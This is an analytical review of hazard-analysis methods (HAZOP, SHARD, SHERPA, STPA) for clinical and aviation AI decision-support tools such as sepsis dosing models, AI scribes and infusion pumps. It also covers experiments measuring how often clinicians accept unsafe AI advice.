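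Another module grades the cancer. Pathologists often disagree about grades, and Jia, Verrill and colleagues cite large differences between and within Dutch laboratories. As with the dose for sepsis, a team would find it hard to define the correct output, so it would also be hard to tell when a pathologist who overrules the software has made an error.

### AI scribes and their unpublished logs

Searches found no public row-by-row hazard log for a machine-learning or language-model tool in service. Some logs for other software are public. NHS Digital released one with *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report*, which covers an interface that decision-support systems use to exchange information. Concentric Health's *Clinical safety case report* covers an app for recording patients' consent and gives no indication that the app uses machine learning.

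Suppliers of AI products usually share their logs with customers privately. Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), advice from a committee that represents family doctors, includes a template letter for requesting assurance documents from suppliers. NHS North East London's *AI Scribes for Primary Care* says that practices in the area can pay £100 to use a service that pools their logs and warns them of additional risks. Participants in the 2016 workshops had asked the NHS to publish anonymised logs for everyone.

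Both documents concern AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. A scribe is a borderline decision-support tool because it proposes a record instead of a treatment. But the clinician must accept or correct the draft, so the user deviations are much the same as for other decision-support tools. A wrong note can also mislead the next doctor.

The guidance gives some idea of what the logs contain. Londonwide LMCs' *Use and adoption of AI ambient scribes in general practice* suggests missing information, delayed output and incorrect information as example hazards, which match SHARD's "omission", "late" and "incorrect". The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI safety scenario ambient scribe* (2025) says scribes can also invent diagnoses or add steps to a treatment plan, both of which would come under "commission". It names automation bias as a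 reason clinicians might accept a draft as complete, and requires them to review every output as a control.

That control depends on attention, which automation bias reduces. Training, the other common control, can create a new deviation. An article from the charity Patient Safety Learning recommends showing users where errors are most likely, but warns that clinicians might then check only those parts.

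One Care's *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) in General Practice* (2025), a toolkit based on a pilot in 51 practices, tells practices to start from the supplier's hazard log, review their own version weekly at first, and use the hazards they find to improve training. It also mentions that some doctors were used to writing up all their consultations together. In a HAZOP this would be a "late" deviation at the review step. A doctor who waits until the end of a busy day to check a draft may remember too little of the consultation to notice a missing symptom. A practice could test this by recording some consultations, with the patients' consent, and counting the errors that remain in notes reviewed immediately and in notes reviewed hours later.

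## Hazards found by other methods in comparable clinical tools

One way to check a HAZOP is to analyse the same system with another method. The sepsis study has a near equivalent in Festor and colleagues' analysis of the AI Clinician, which also recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors. To find hazards, they drew on expert clinicians and the medical literature instead of guidewords. Overall, they followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), in which a team turns hazards into safety requirements, tests the model against those requirements and uses the results to improve it.

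### Four dangerous decisions in sepsis treatment

Some sepsis dosing decisions look dangerous to nearly all doctors, even though they disagree about the right doses. The team defined four such decisions, covering too little and too much of each treatment, and searched for them at 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III, the database that Jia and colleagues had also used.

| | Decision | Patient's state | Decision points in that state | Times clinicians made the decision |
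|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No vasopressor, and 20 ml of fluid an hour or less | Blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Highest vasopressor dose, above 0.65 mcg/kg/min | Blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| C | No fluid | Blood pressure 55 or less; central venous pressure 5 or less | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | Highest fluid dose, above 240 ml an hour | Blood pressure 75 or more; central venous pressure 15 or more; over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

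(Blood pressure here means mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat. Central venous pressure, taken near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. Both are in millimetres of mercury.)

Doctors probably didn't just overlook more than half of the cases in scenario A. Festor and colleagues trained further models to predict when clinicians would make each decision, and found that the untreated patients in scenario A tended to be less ill. Their doctors may have chosen to tolerate low blood pressure. Some dying patients probably also remained in the data, despite efforts to exclude them. The patients in scenario B tended to be sicker, and Festor and colleagues suggest that staff may have left some of them on a high dose by mistake. The records gave some evidence for these causes, which a HAZOP team would have to imagine.

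Low and high blood pressure have no exact agreed thresholds, so the team repeated the comparison over a range of them. The original AI Clinician made fewer dangerous decisions than the clinicians in scenarios A, B and D. In scenario C, the difference was not statistically significant. Jia and colleagues could usefully have varied their 0.75 threshold for a sudden change in the same way.

### A penalty of 30 points

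The AI Clinician originally learned from a reward that depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points for every recorded decision that matched one of the four scenarios, then retrained the model. They found by trial and error that a penalty of 30 was needed to change the model's recommendations.

| | Dangerous decisions | Share of decision points | Estimated policy value |
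|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | 0 |
| Original model | 20,079 | 2.0% | 99.5 |
| Retrained model | 18,929 | 1.9% | 90 |

The retrained model made 12% fewer dangerous decisions than the clinicians, but more than half of that reduction was already present in the original model. Retraining removed 1,150 of the original model's 20,079 dangerous recommendations, or about 6%. As with sudden changes in dose, a rule could have blocked the remaining 18,929 before a doctor saw them, since each scenario is defined by a simple test on measurements in the patient's record.

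The clinicians' counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than their published total. Some decisions may fit two scenarios, but the round number looks like an addition error. If so, the reduction was nearer 16%. Either way, most of the clinicians' total comes from scenario A, where the doctors may have had good reasons that the records do not contain.

The fall in policy value from 99.5 to 90 is hard to interpret as a trade-off for safety, because the team changed the reward between the two estimates. Policy value is the total reward that a model's decisions would earn on average. If both models kept the same number of patients alive, but the retrained model incurred a 30-point penalty for about one in every three patients, its value would fall by roughly 10 points without any patient faring worse.

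Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the added penalties would lower the estimate. They still conclude that they improved safety without substantially reducing performance. The two figures can't show whether that is true. The team could have scored both models with the original reward, which counts only survival, but they would still have been estimating the results of treatments that the patients in the records never received.

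### Hazards at one moment and over time

A team might get these four scenarios by applying "less" and "more" to the fluid and vasopressor parameters, although Festor and colleagues did not use guidewords. The table compares these scenarios with the six vasopressor hazards from the SHARD analysis by Jia and colleagues.

| Hazard from the SHARD analysis | Closest scenario | What the scenario leaves out |
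|---|---|---|
| Omission: no vasopressor | A | Patients who receive more than a little fluid, or whose blood pressure is 55 or higher |
| Commission: unnecessary vasopressor | B | Any dose below the highest; any patient without high blood pressure |
| Incorrect: wrong vasopressor | None | The whole hazard; the model recommends an amount, not a particular drug |
| Incorrect: wrong dose | A and B | Everything between the extremes |
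| Incorrect: sudden change in dose | None | The whole hazard |
| Late: delayed vasopressor | A | How long the patient has waited |

Each of the four scenarios covers a single decision, although Scenario D partly reflects the past through the fluid that has accumulated. A patient whose blood pressure stayed at 70 could therefore receive no vasopressor at noon, the highest dose at four o'clock and none at eight without matching any scenario. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a paper on a simulated environment for testing reinforcement learning, cites Jia and colleagues on this danger. It notes that a model that chooses each dose from the patient's current state alone may change the dose suddenly and often.

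The guideword "commission" would also have been useful. In 2019, Jeter and colleagues objected that the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure. The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the model could have learned some incorrect decisions and was not ready for clinical use. None of the four scenarios tests for vasopressor recommendations at normal blood pressure. The retrained model recommended low doses of vasopressors more often than the original, perhaps to treat low blood pressure that doctors had left alone. It may also have recommended them more often for patients who did not need them, and counting the recommendations made at normal blood pressure would have shown whether it did.

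In other respects, the scenarios were better than the guideword hazards. Festor and colleagues defined all four of their scenarios numerically and tested each one. Jia and colleagues tested only one of their six hazards, and a hazard such as "The patient receives a vasopressor unnecessarily" cannot be counted until someone defines "unnecessarily". Three of the scenarios also cover fluids, which the published SHARD analysis left for later.

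The comparison does not show that experts without guidewords would miss a sudden change in dose. Jia and Habli worked on both studies, which the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* lists as outputs of one project. Jia had described the sudden-change hazard two years before the AI Clinician study appeared. At least two members of the later team therefore knew about it, and the team chose to examine overdosing and underdosing. They say many other hazards remain to be added.

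Both teams counted what a model recommended for patients in old records. No doctor saw the recommendations, so neither count includes a user deviation. Finding user deviations requires a method that starts with the staff, followed by a simulation to check whether those deviations occur.

### SHERPA and its list of human errors

One such method is the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), which engineers developed in the 1980s for the nuclear industry. *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?* (Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues, 2024) describes how the analyst breaks a job into small steps and assigns each step to one of five types. Each type has its own list of possible errors, with 24 across the five lists. The examples in the table are illustrative and involve a nurse or doctor using an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein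 at a controlled rate.

| Type of step | Number of errors listed | One of the errors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 9 | Right action on wrong object | Nurse loads the insulin syringe into the wrong pump |
| Checking | 5 | Wrong check on right object | Nurse checks that the pump is running, but not whether the rate suits the patient |
| Information retrieval | 4 | Information incorrectly interpreted | Nurse takes a forecast of blood sugar for a current reading |
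| Communication | 4 | Information communication incomplete | Nurse tells the next shift the current rate, but not that it has doubled overnight |
| Selection | 2 | Wrong selection | Doctor chooses the wrong insulin protocol |

For each plausible error, the analyst records the consequences, the conditions that make it more likely and possible improvements. Analysts should first look for ways to rely less on people, and only then for ways to make the task easier.

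Like HAZOP, SHERPA gives the analyst a fixed list of prompts at every step, but its prompts are more specific about human error. A team applying SHARD to a nurse's check would have to put several different mistakes under "incorrect", even though they need different fixes, such as clearer labels if the nurse checks the wrong pump, or guidance on what else to look at if the nurse checks only that the pump is running. SHERPA's column for conditions would also have prompted Jia to record what makes automation bias likely.

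SHERPA has no list of errors for the software, so a team would need another method to find how the pump itself could go wrong. It also predicts errors without observing them. Human Reliability's *predicting and preventing human error* (2025), a page from a consultancy that promotes the method, tells medical device manufacturers to always combine SHERPA with usability tests.

### An infusion pump that makes its own decisions

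The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes a project that used SHERPA to study future infusion pumps in intensive care. The project also used FRAM, a method for examining how everyday variations in work affect one another, and SMART, the hazard-recording tool that Habli and colleagues had piloted on electronic prescribing.

In the main scenario, a 68-year-old patient with diabetes and sepsis needs insulin. The pump measures blood sugar continuously, learns how the patient responds and changes the insulin rate within set limits. It does this without anyone's approval, so it is not a decision-support tool, but the nurse still has to notice when the pump is wrong, much as a doctor has to notice wrong advice.

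In *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020) carried out the analysis with an anaesthetist, an intensive-care nurse and a pharmacist, and interviewed ten more clinicians. They mapped how staff manage infusions now, used SHERPA to look for human errors, and then mapped the same work with the new pump. The paper has no SHERPA table, so readers cannot tell whether a finding came from the error list or the clinicians' comments.

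The team's main concern was handover from the pump to the staff. The pump has to detect that it is losing control of the patient's blood sugar, then alert the right person at the right time with the right information. If the alert comes only after the pump has failed, the nurse has little time to understand the problem. A HAZOP team would reach the same question by applying the guide word "late" to the alert. Defining the right time would be harder, because an alert that comes early enough to be useful will sometimes be unnecessary.

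HAZOP could easily misjudge another finding, that nurses sometimes give a drug before the doctor has written the prescription and ask for it afterwards. They consider how risky the drug is, how urgently the patient needs it and whether a doctor is available. The practice breaks the hospital's protocol but helps the unit run smoothly. A HAZOP team that took its design intent from the protocol would record the nurse's action as a deviation and might recommend that the pump be set not to start without an electronic prescription, which could delay an urgent drug. Sujan and colleagues instead propose a manual override, with reminders to the doctor to complete the prescription.

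To illustrate automation bias, they imagine a pump that has managed many patients with sepsis well but fails to recognise that a particular patient needs tighter control. They suggest that the pump should explain its decisions and that staff should learn how it can fail, but acknowledge that the evidence for such measures is weak. They cite a study of self-driving cars in which drivers received training and specific instructions about the car's limits, yet within a week were spending most of their time on their phones or reading.

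### What staff expected of the pump

*Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 hospital staff, four former intensive-care patients, five technology developers and four regulators about the same kind of pump. None of the interviewees had used one, so the interviews are evidence of what people expected, not of what would happen. They are still useful for finding hazards because the staff knew details of the work that a procedure leaves out.

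Some participants expected the self-adjusting pump to save nurses time. One nurse disagreed, saying that checking and adjusting a pump takes only seconds and is part of assessing the patient. While doing it, the nurse looks at the patient and may notice that something is wrong before any number changes. With the new pump, nurses would have one less reason to go to the bedside. The hospital would then lose a safeguard that probably isn't in any worksheet, because nobody designed it as one. A HAZOP of the new pump could reveal this loss if the team first listed everything nurses accomplish when they adjust the old one.

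Staff also feared losing the skills they would need if the pump failed, and some had seen colleagues' skills decline after earlier systems were introduced. This decline takes months or years, like the drift that Chambers added to the list of guidewords, so a team examining one infusion at a time could miss it.

One member of staff described how hard it would be to decide when the pump should alert someone. Suppose the plan is to give one or two millilitres of insulin an hour, the pump has reached four, and after 15 minutes the patient's blood sugar is still very high. The pump could go to six, eight or twelve, or it could call someone. A low threshold would produce more alerts, and a member of staff may face over 1,000 alarms in a shift, according to research that Sujan and colleagues cite. If a HAZOP lists "add an alert" in its action column, it should also add a row in which the nurse ignores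 the alert.

### STPA and its four steps

Trust, skill and attention all change as people work with a machine. Supporters of System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, argue that it deals with such interactions better than older methods because it treats safety as a matter of control. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied it to three AI systems, including a tool that warns clinicians of sepsis in premature babies. They describe four steps:

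1. The analysts list the losses to prevent, such as harm to a patient, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. They also set the boundary of what they can control.
2. They draw a control structure. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, sends control actions to whatever it controls and receives feedback. It chooses its actions using a process model, meaning its picture of the current situation.
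3. They look for unsafe control actions. They ask when it would be dangerous to take an action, to omit it, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could come about, for instance because feedback was missing or the process model was wrong. They then write safety requirements to prevent these scenarios.

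The questions in the third step overlap heavily with SHARD's guidewords. Omitting an action corresponds to "omission", and wrong timing corresponds to "early" and "late". STPA adds duration. It also requires the analyst to state the context in which the action is dangerous, whereas in a SHARD table the analyst could stop at "wrong dose". Scenario B for the AI Clinician nearly has the STPA form, since it specifies the highest vasopressor dose *for a patient with high blood pressure*.

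### STPA applied to a diagnosis tool

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to a tool that analyses medical images and suggests a diagnosis. The control structure has three main parts: the clinician, the diagnosis software and a module that explains the software's output. The clinician runs the software, asks for clarification, checks the diagnosis and makes the final decision. The software and the explanation module send information back.

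The team identified 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios, and derived six design guidelines from them. The table shows some of the unsafe actions and the features the team built into a prototype screen in response.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Guideline | Feature on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Gives a wrong or misleading diagnosis | Show the system's status and reliability | Confidence score; progress indicator |
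| Explanation module | Gives an unclear or incomplete explanation | Make explanations clear and consistent with one another | Structured panels; score for agreement between explanations |
| Clinician | Does not check the diagnosis adequately | Encourage appropriate trust; limit mental effort | Reminders to verify; uncluttered layout |
| Clinician | Relies on the diagnosis without verifying the reasoning | Encourage appropriate trust | Prompts to reflect |
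| Clinician | Disregards the software's advice altogether | Encourage appropriate trust | Prompts to reflect |

The remaining guideline is to let clinicians ask for further explanation when they need it.

The last row covers users rejecting correct advice, a deviation that the sepsis analysis largely omitted. STPA did not uncover it, because the team had already entered "algorithm aversion" as a hazard in the first step, along with over-reliance on the software. The matching constraints, that the clinician "must not rely too heavily" on the system and must avoid algorithm aversion, restate the hazards as instructions, and nobody could test whether a design satisfies them. The same prompt to reflect is supposed to correct both errors, but it may make a clinician who rightly accepted the diagnosis doubt it.

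### Forty images and no clinicians

Hagiwara and colleagues tested one feature, the agreement score. They trained an image-recognition model to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles and ran it on 40 images. For each image, they used two methods to highlight the areas that influenced the model's diagnosis. The score is the area both methods highlighted divided by the total area highlighted by either, so a score of 1 means complete agreement. The team intended low scores to warn clinicians to look more carefully.

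The average score was 0.13, with a variance of 0.01, and the team treats a score of 0.4 or less as low agreement. At least four in five images must therefore have scored below 0.4, so a warning at that level would appear for most patients. Clinicians would probably soon ignore it, as the intensive-care staff might ignore their alarms.

In the team's worked example, the software confidently classifies an unusual mole as melanoma, and the clinician reviews the case because of a score of 0.363. But that score is nearly three times the average. If it means the same thing in the example as in the average, a clinician who had used the tool for a week would see it as unusually good agreement.

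A second pair of methods, which compared the visual concepts behind each diagnosis, agreed better, with an average similarity of 0.70. Low agreement is useful as a warning only if it predicts errors, but the team did not report whether the software was wrong more often when agreement was low for either pair. They accept that several explanations can agree even when the diagnosis is wrong, and that disagreement does not prove an error.

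No clinician took part in the test, and the team leaves user studies for later. They point out that their screen could cause automation bias, since a clinician might read its short computer-written summary and skip the evidence underneath. A HAZOP team could apply SHARD to that summary as a new node, starting with the possibility that it omits the disagreement.

### The case against HAZOP

Hagiwara and colleagues prefer STPA for two main reasons. They say that guideword methods deal mainly with failures of the AI's functions and too little with how clinicians interpret, trust and act on its output, and that HAZOP and SHARD do not explicitly represent feedback. In a comparison table, they rate how explicitly each method represents the interaction between people and AI, giving HAZOP, SHARD and SMART "moderate" and STPA "explicit". The ratings are the team's own, and the team did not apply the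 methods to the same tool.

The sepsis study, which Hagiwara and colleagues do not cite, contradicts the first reason. Most of its 19 causes of a sudden change in dose lay outside the model, including a doctor accepting a sharp change through automation bias. Other guideword studies fit the criticism better. The published worksheet for the hypertension tool has no row for a user deviation, and the SMART pilot, which Hagiwara and colleagues do cite, excluded wrong clinical decisions.

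Their point about feedback is stronger. A HAZOP row starts with a cause and ends at a consequence, but a doctor's response to one recommendation affects what happens next. If a doctor rejects the sepsis model's dose, the next recommendation should take account of the dose the patient actually received. An analyst drawing an STPA control structure would have to show how that information gets back to the model. The analyst would also ask what the doctor believes the current dose to be and where that belief comes from, which leads quickly to the idea of showing the current dose beside the recommended one. A HAZOP team can find the same problems by treating the return of information as a node, but the method doesn't require this.

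STPA does not guarantee broad coverage either. Hagiwara and colleagues excluded poor data and algorithm failures from their analysis, so they could not trace a wrong diagnosis to its source. The sepsis team, by contrast, traced a wrong dose to another patient's test results. The SMART team likewise excluded clinicians' mistakes before its analysis began. Many hazards were therefore missed because of the scope each team chose, and a different method would not have found them.

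## What people did when the advice was wrong

The analysts in the earlier sections listed errors such as a doctor accepting a bad dose or a controller overlooking a change, but they mostly had to guess how often these would happen. A few experiments have measured how often people make such errors. Two gave intensive-care doctors faulty advice on treating sepsis, and a European aviation project tested a warning tool with air traffic controllers. None of these tools has a published HAZOP, so the results apply to types of user deviation rather than to any particular worksheet.

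### Unsafe doses at a simulated bedside

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care doctors, one at a time, in a mock hospital room at Imperial College London. The room had a patient mannequin, a monitor with working alarms, a paper chart and a nurse, played by one of the researchers. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and followed the same steps for each:

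1. The doctor examined the patient and chose a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the next hour.
2. The doctor rated their own confidence and could ask for a senior colleague's opinion.
3. A screen showed the AI system's recommendation, with explanations.
4. The doctor chose the doses again and could again ask for help.
5. The doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to give it automatically.

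The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, without an AI system, and gave each doctor four safe ones and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were extreme, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. The first recommendation was always safe, so that doctors would start with some trust in the system.

| | Safe advice (152 cases) | Unsafe advice (76 cases) |
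|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion after seeing it | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in the doctor's fluid dose | 80 ml an hour | 40 ml an hour |
| Average change in the doctor's vasopressor dose | 0.01 mcg/kg/min | 0.08 mcg/kg/min |

Doctors let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. The article's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92%, but that figure also counts doctors who would not have stopped the advice but had asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues reason that the senior doctor would most likely have rejected the advice. That may be so, but doctors asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so a request for help doesn't show that the doctor had noticed a problem. A request also protects the patient only if a senior colleague is free.

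Experience made little difference to how often doctors stopped unsafe recommendations. Those with less than five years in intensive care stopped 79% and the rest stopped 83%, a gap that could easily be chance. The junior doctors asked for a second opinion far more often, 70% of the time against 28%. Junior doctors using the tool on a night shift with nobody to ask would not have that safeguard, which was available in the experiment.

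In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it, and none switched the other way. The researchers accept that two people are too few to estimate a rate, but none of the published worksheets has a row for a colleague arguing for the machine's advice.

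### Where the doctors looked

Half of the doctors wore eye-tracking glasses that worked well enough to give usable data. They looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but paid no more attention to the explanations on it. They also didn't look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more. They had only just examined the patient, so perhaps they remembered what they needed. (The group analyses the eye-tracking further in a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024).)

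This finding weakens the case for a mitigation that several teams relied on. One of the four explanations showed the three past cases that had most influenced the recommendation, which is close to the "show similar patients" entry in the hypertension worksheet. Doctors did not turn to this explanation more when the advice was wrong.

### Rejecting the advice and moving towards it

The last row of the table is the most worrying. An unsafe recommendation moved the average vasopressor dose eight times as far as a safe one did. To see how far doctors followed the advice, the team calculated an influence score:

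influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it. The score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Because the unsafe doses were further from what doctors had planned, moving the same fraction of the way toward them could mean a much bigger change in the patient's dose.

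Suppose a doctor plans 0.2 mcg/kg/min, sees a recommendation of 0.8 and settles on 0.35. The score is the change in dose divided by the gap between the plan and the recommendation, which is 0.15 / 0.6, or 0.25. This doctor might well say they would stop the recommendation, and the experiment would count that as a success, yet the patient gets 75% more than the doctor first intended. In one scenario where the unsafe advice clearly influenced the dose, the effect seemed to disappear once the team excluded the doctors who had asked for a second opinion. The doctors who changed their doses most may have been the ones who knew they were unsure.

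An earlier experiment by the same group, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), showed that AI advice shifts the doses doctors choose for patients described on paper. The worksheets in the earlier sections treat the decision as a choice between accepting and rejecting the advice, so they have no row for a doctor who moves partway toward it.

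### What the 83% depends on

Experts decided which recommendations were unsafe, because nobody knows the right dose for a patient with sepsis. The team chose extreme doses and had specialists outside the experiment check that the cases were credible. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the stopping rate too high. The experiment shows how often doctors agree with experts about doses that most doctors would find alarming, but it is much less informative about smaller errors, such as a dose that is wrong by half.

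Other parts of the design probably pushed the rate up too. The doctors were under no time pressure, and one recommendation in three was unsafe. They knew that nobody had yet tested the system on real patients, and the final question practically prompted them to look for danger. They had also committed to a dose before seeing the advice, as in the workflow that Jia and colleagues designed for the sepsis model. Jia and colleagues expected hospitals to simplify that workflow later, and the 83% applies to the careful version.

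The figure was much lower in the mammogram experiment that Dratsch and colleagues report in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. So the person's check failed about one time in six at the simulated bedside and between five and eight times in ten with the mammograms, while Chambers's calculation for the factory vehicle assumed one in ten. Because the rate varies this much between tasks, an analyst who needs a probability for "the doctor checks" can't take it from a different task.

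The doctors would also have stopped 29% of safe recommendations. This matters because a doctor who rejects everything would catch every unsafe dose. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore uses a definition of good reliance that requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. If a tool gave one unsafe recommendation in 100, doctors stopping recommendations at the experiment's rates would stop about 35 safe ones for every unsafe one. They would presumably become less strict as they got used to a tool that was nearly always right. It is unclear how far the 83% stop rate for unsafe recommendations would fall as a result.

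### Doctors who improved poor advice

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) report a larger, newer experiment that used a real model and had a more encouraging result. They first tested the model on the records of 6,928 patients. Its estimated results were better than the clinicians' overall, but not in complicated cases, such as patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems, where doctors are most likely to want help.

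The team then gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six complicated written cases. For each case, the doctor chose a combination of fluid and vasopressor amounts from a grid. Five sepsis experts had scored every combination beforehand. Each doctor handled one case without advice and saw one of three kinds of advice on the rest.

| What the doctor saw | Decisions that were optimal | If doctors had always followed the advice |
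|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three forms of advice led to significantly different results from no advice, so the experiment doesn't establish that the tool helped. But doctors who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it, and significantly better than doctors who saw options to avoid.

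Doctors who received advice chose the recommended square 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for doctors without advice. The increase was no greater for good advice than for poor, which is ordinary over-reliance. Their results held up despite poor advice because they often chose a square next to the recommended one instead. They did this 38.8% of the time when the advice was poor, compared with 25.5% for doctors without advice, but less often than unaided doctors when the advice was good. Among decisions made with poor advice, the neighbouring squares were optimal far more often than squares further away.

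This seems to contradict the simulation, where moving towards unsafe advice looked like a hazard, perhaps because the advice differed in how bad it was. A doctor who adjusts a recommendation that is one step from a good treatment can end up choosing the good treatment, but if a recommended dose is ten times too high, every step towards it makes things worse. A HAZOP team could allow for this by splitting "incorrect" into slightly wrong and grossly wrong doses and asking what a partial adjustment would do in each case.

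The results from the "options to avoid" group show that a mitigation listed in the action column can introduce deviations of its own. Doctors in this group saw a list of dangerous treatments instead of a recommendation, which a team could easily propose as a cautious alternative. They made the lowest share of optimal decisions, and many wrote that they would rather see what to do. When the list wrongly included a good treatment, a "commission" deviation, doctors chose that treatment 4.1% of the time instead of 15.5%.

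The reason a single recommendation worked best is less certain. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that it made doctors reconsider the case. Seven doctors wrote something similar, five of them in the group shown a single recommendation, and one compared it to having someone watch over their shoulder. Half of the doctors finished the whole study within 18 minutes, but over a month of daily use the feeling of being watched could wear off and the benefit could disappear.

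### A warning that is usually absent

The SafeOPS project studied a tool that warns tower controllers of a go-around, when a landing aircraft breaks off its approach and climbs away. Go-arounds are a normal, safe procedure and happen in about three of every 1,000 approaches. They become awkward when another aircraft has just taken off from the same runway and the two routes cross. The pilots are busy flying, so the controller may not hear about the go-around for tens of seconds. SafeOPS trained a model on radar and weather data to predict go-arounds while the aircraft is still several miles out. When the model predicts one, the aircraft changes colour on the controller's radar screen.

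Instead of using HAZOP, the project started from the Accident-Incident Model of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation (Abate and Humm, 2022, *D3.2 Integrated risk framework*). The model is a set of ready-made diagrams for accidents such as a runway collision. Each diagram shows the barriers that prevent the accident and, under each barrier, a fault tree of the errors that could defeat it. For example, a wrong clearance causes trouble only if the controller issues it *and* the pilot carries it out without noticing the mistake. The analysts went through the diagrams with controllers, marked where a prediction could make a difference, and added new errors such as "misleading go-around prediction".

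This identified user deviations much like those a guideword analysis might find. A controller might let a vehicle cross the runway, expecting the next aircraft to go around, but the aircraft lands. A controller might cancel a take-off when the aircraft is already rolling, and it runs off the end of the runway. A controller might see no alert, assume that the aircraft will land, and have no plan ready when it doesn't.

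The last of these matters most because of how the team tuned the model. SafeOPS aimed for about 90% precision (the share of alerts that are right) and accepted about 20% recall (the share of go-arounds that get an alert). Out of 100 go-arounds, the tool would predict 20 and miss 80. It would also give about two false alerts, since 20 / 0.9 is about 22 alerts in total.

Controllers preferred alerts they could treat as almost certain. The alarms they already use are deterministic, warning that two aircraft will collide if neither turns. A probability is harder to act on, and Humm and Abate (2022), in *D3.3 Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information*, ask what 80% on a display should mean to a controller, compared with 85% or 99%. Controllers worried less about go-arounds the tool failed to predict, since they get no warning of any go-arounds today.

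Recall also depends on how early the prediction comes. For Munich airport, the published percentages work out as follows for every 100 go-arounds:

| Distance from the runway | Predicted | Unannounced | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 nautical miles | 5 | 95 | 2 |
| 6 nautical miles | 8 | 92 | 1 |
| 4 nautical miles | 21 | 79 | 3 |
| 2 nautical miles | 34 | 66 | 5 |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 129 go-arounds, a fifth of those in the Munich data. At four miles that would mean only 31 alerts, 27 of them correct, so the true precision could plausibly be from about 70% to 95%.

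If a HAZOP team wrote the design intent as "the tool warns the controller of go-arounds", four go-arounds in five would count as deviations under the guideword "omission", because the tool gives no alert for them. A better statement would be: "An alert means that a go-around is very likely. No alert means that the controller should be as ready for a go-around as before." The Munich figures support the second part. About 2.9 in 1,000 of all approaches end in a go-around, and about 2.3 in 1,000 still do when there is no alert at four miles. With this intent, a missing alert is normal, and the deviation to examine is a controller who becomes less ready for a go-around because of it.

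### Five controllers and a simulated radar screen

*Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept* (Beller, Kurth and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2022 workshops in which SafeOPS tested the idea with five tower controllers. A laptop showed a simplified radar picture with one aircraft arriving and one departing. The controller gave instructions aloud and an operator entered them. The prediction model was not running, and the team had programmed each alert in advance. The scenarios assumed dense traffic, crossing routes and poor visibility, which occurs at Munich 20% to 25% of the time.

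Beller, Özer and colleagues later published the results in this form in *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*. "Actions" are the controller's instructions and calls to colleagues.

| Alert at | What the controllers did | If the alert was right | If the alert was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 miles | Kept the departing aircraft off the runway and cleared the other to land | Safe separation; 5 actions instead of 6; departure missed its slot | Aircraft landed; 3 actions, as usual; departure missed its slot |
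| 4 miles | Held the departing aircraft on the runway and ordered the other to go around | Safe separation; 4 actions instead of 6; departure used its slot | An aircraft that would have landed went around; 4 actions instead of 3 |
| 2 miles | Carried on, because the departure already had its take-off clearance | No real change | No change |

(The project report counts three more actions in every scenario, so the differences are the same.)

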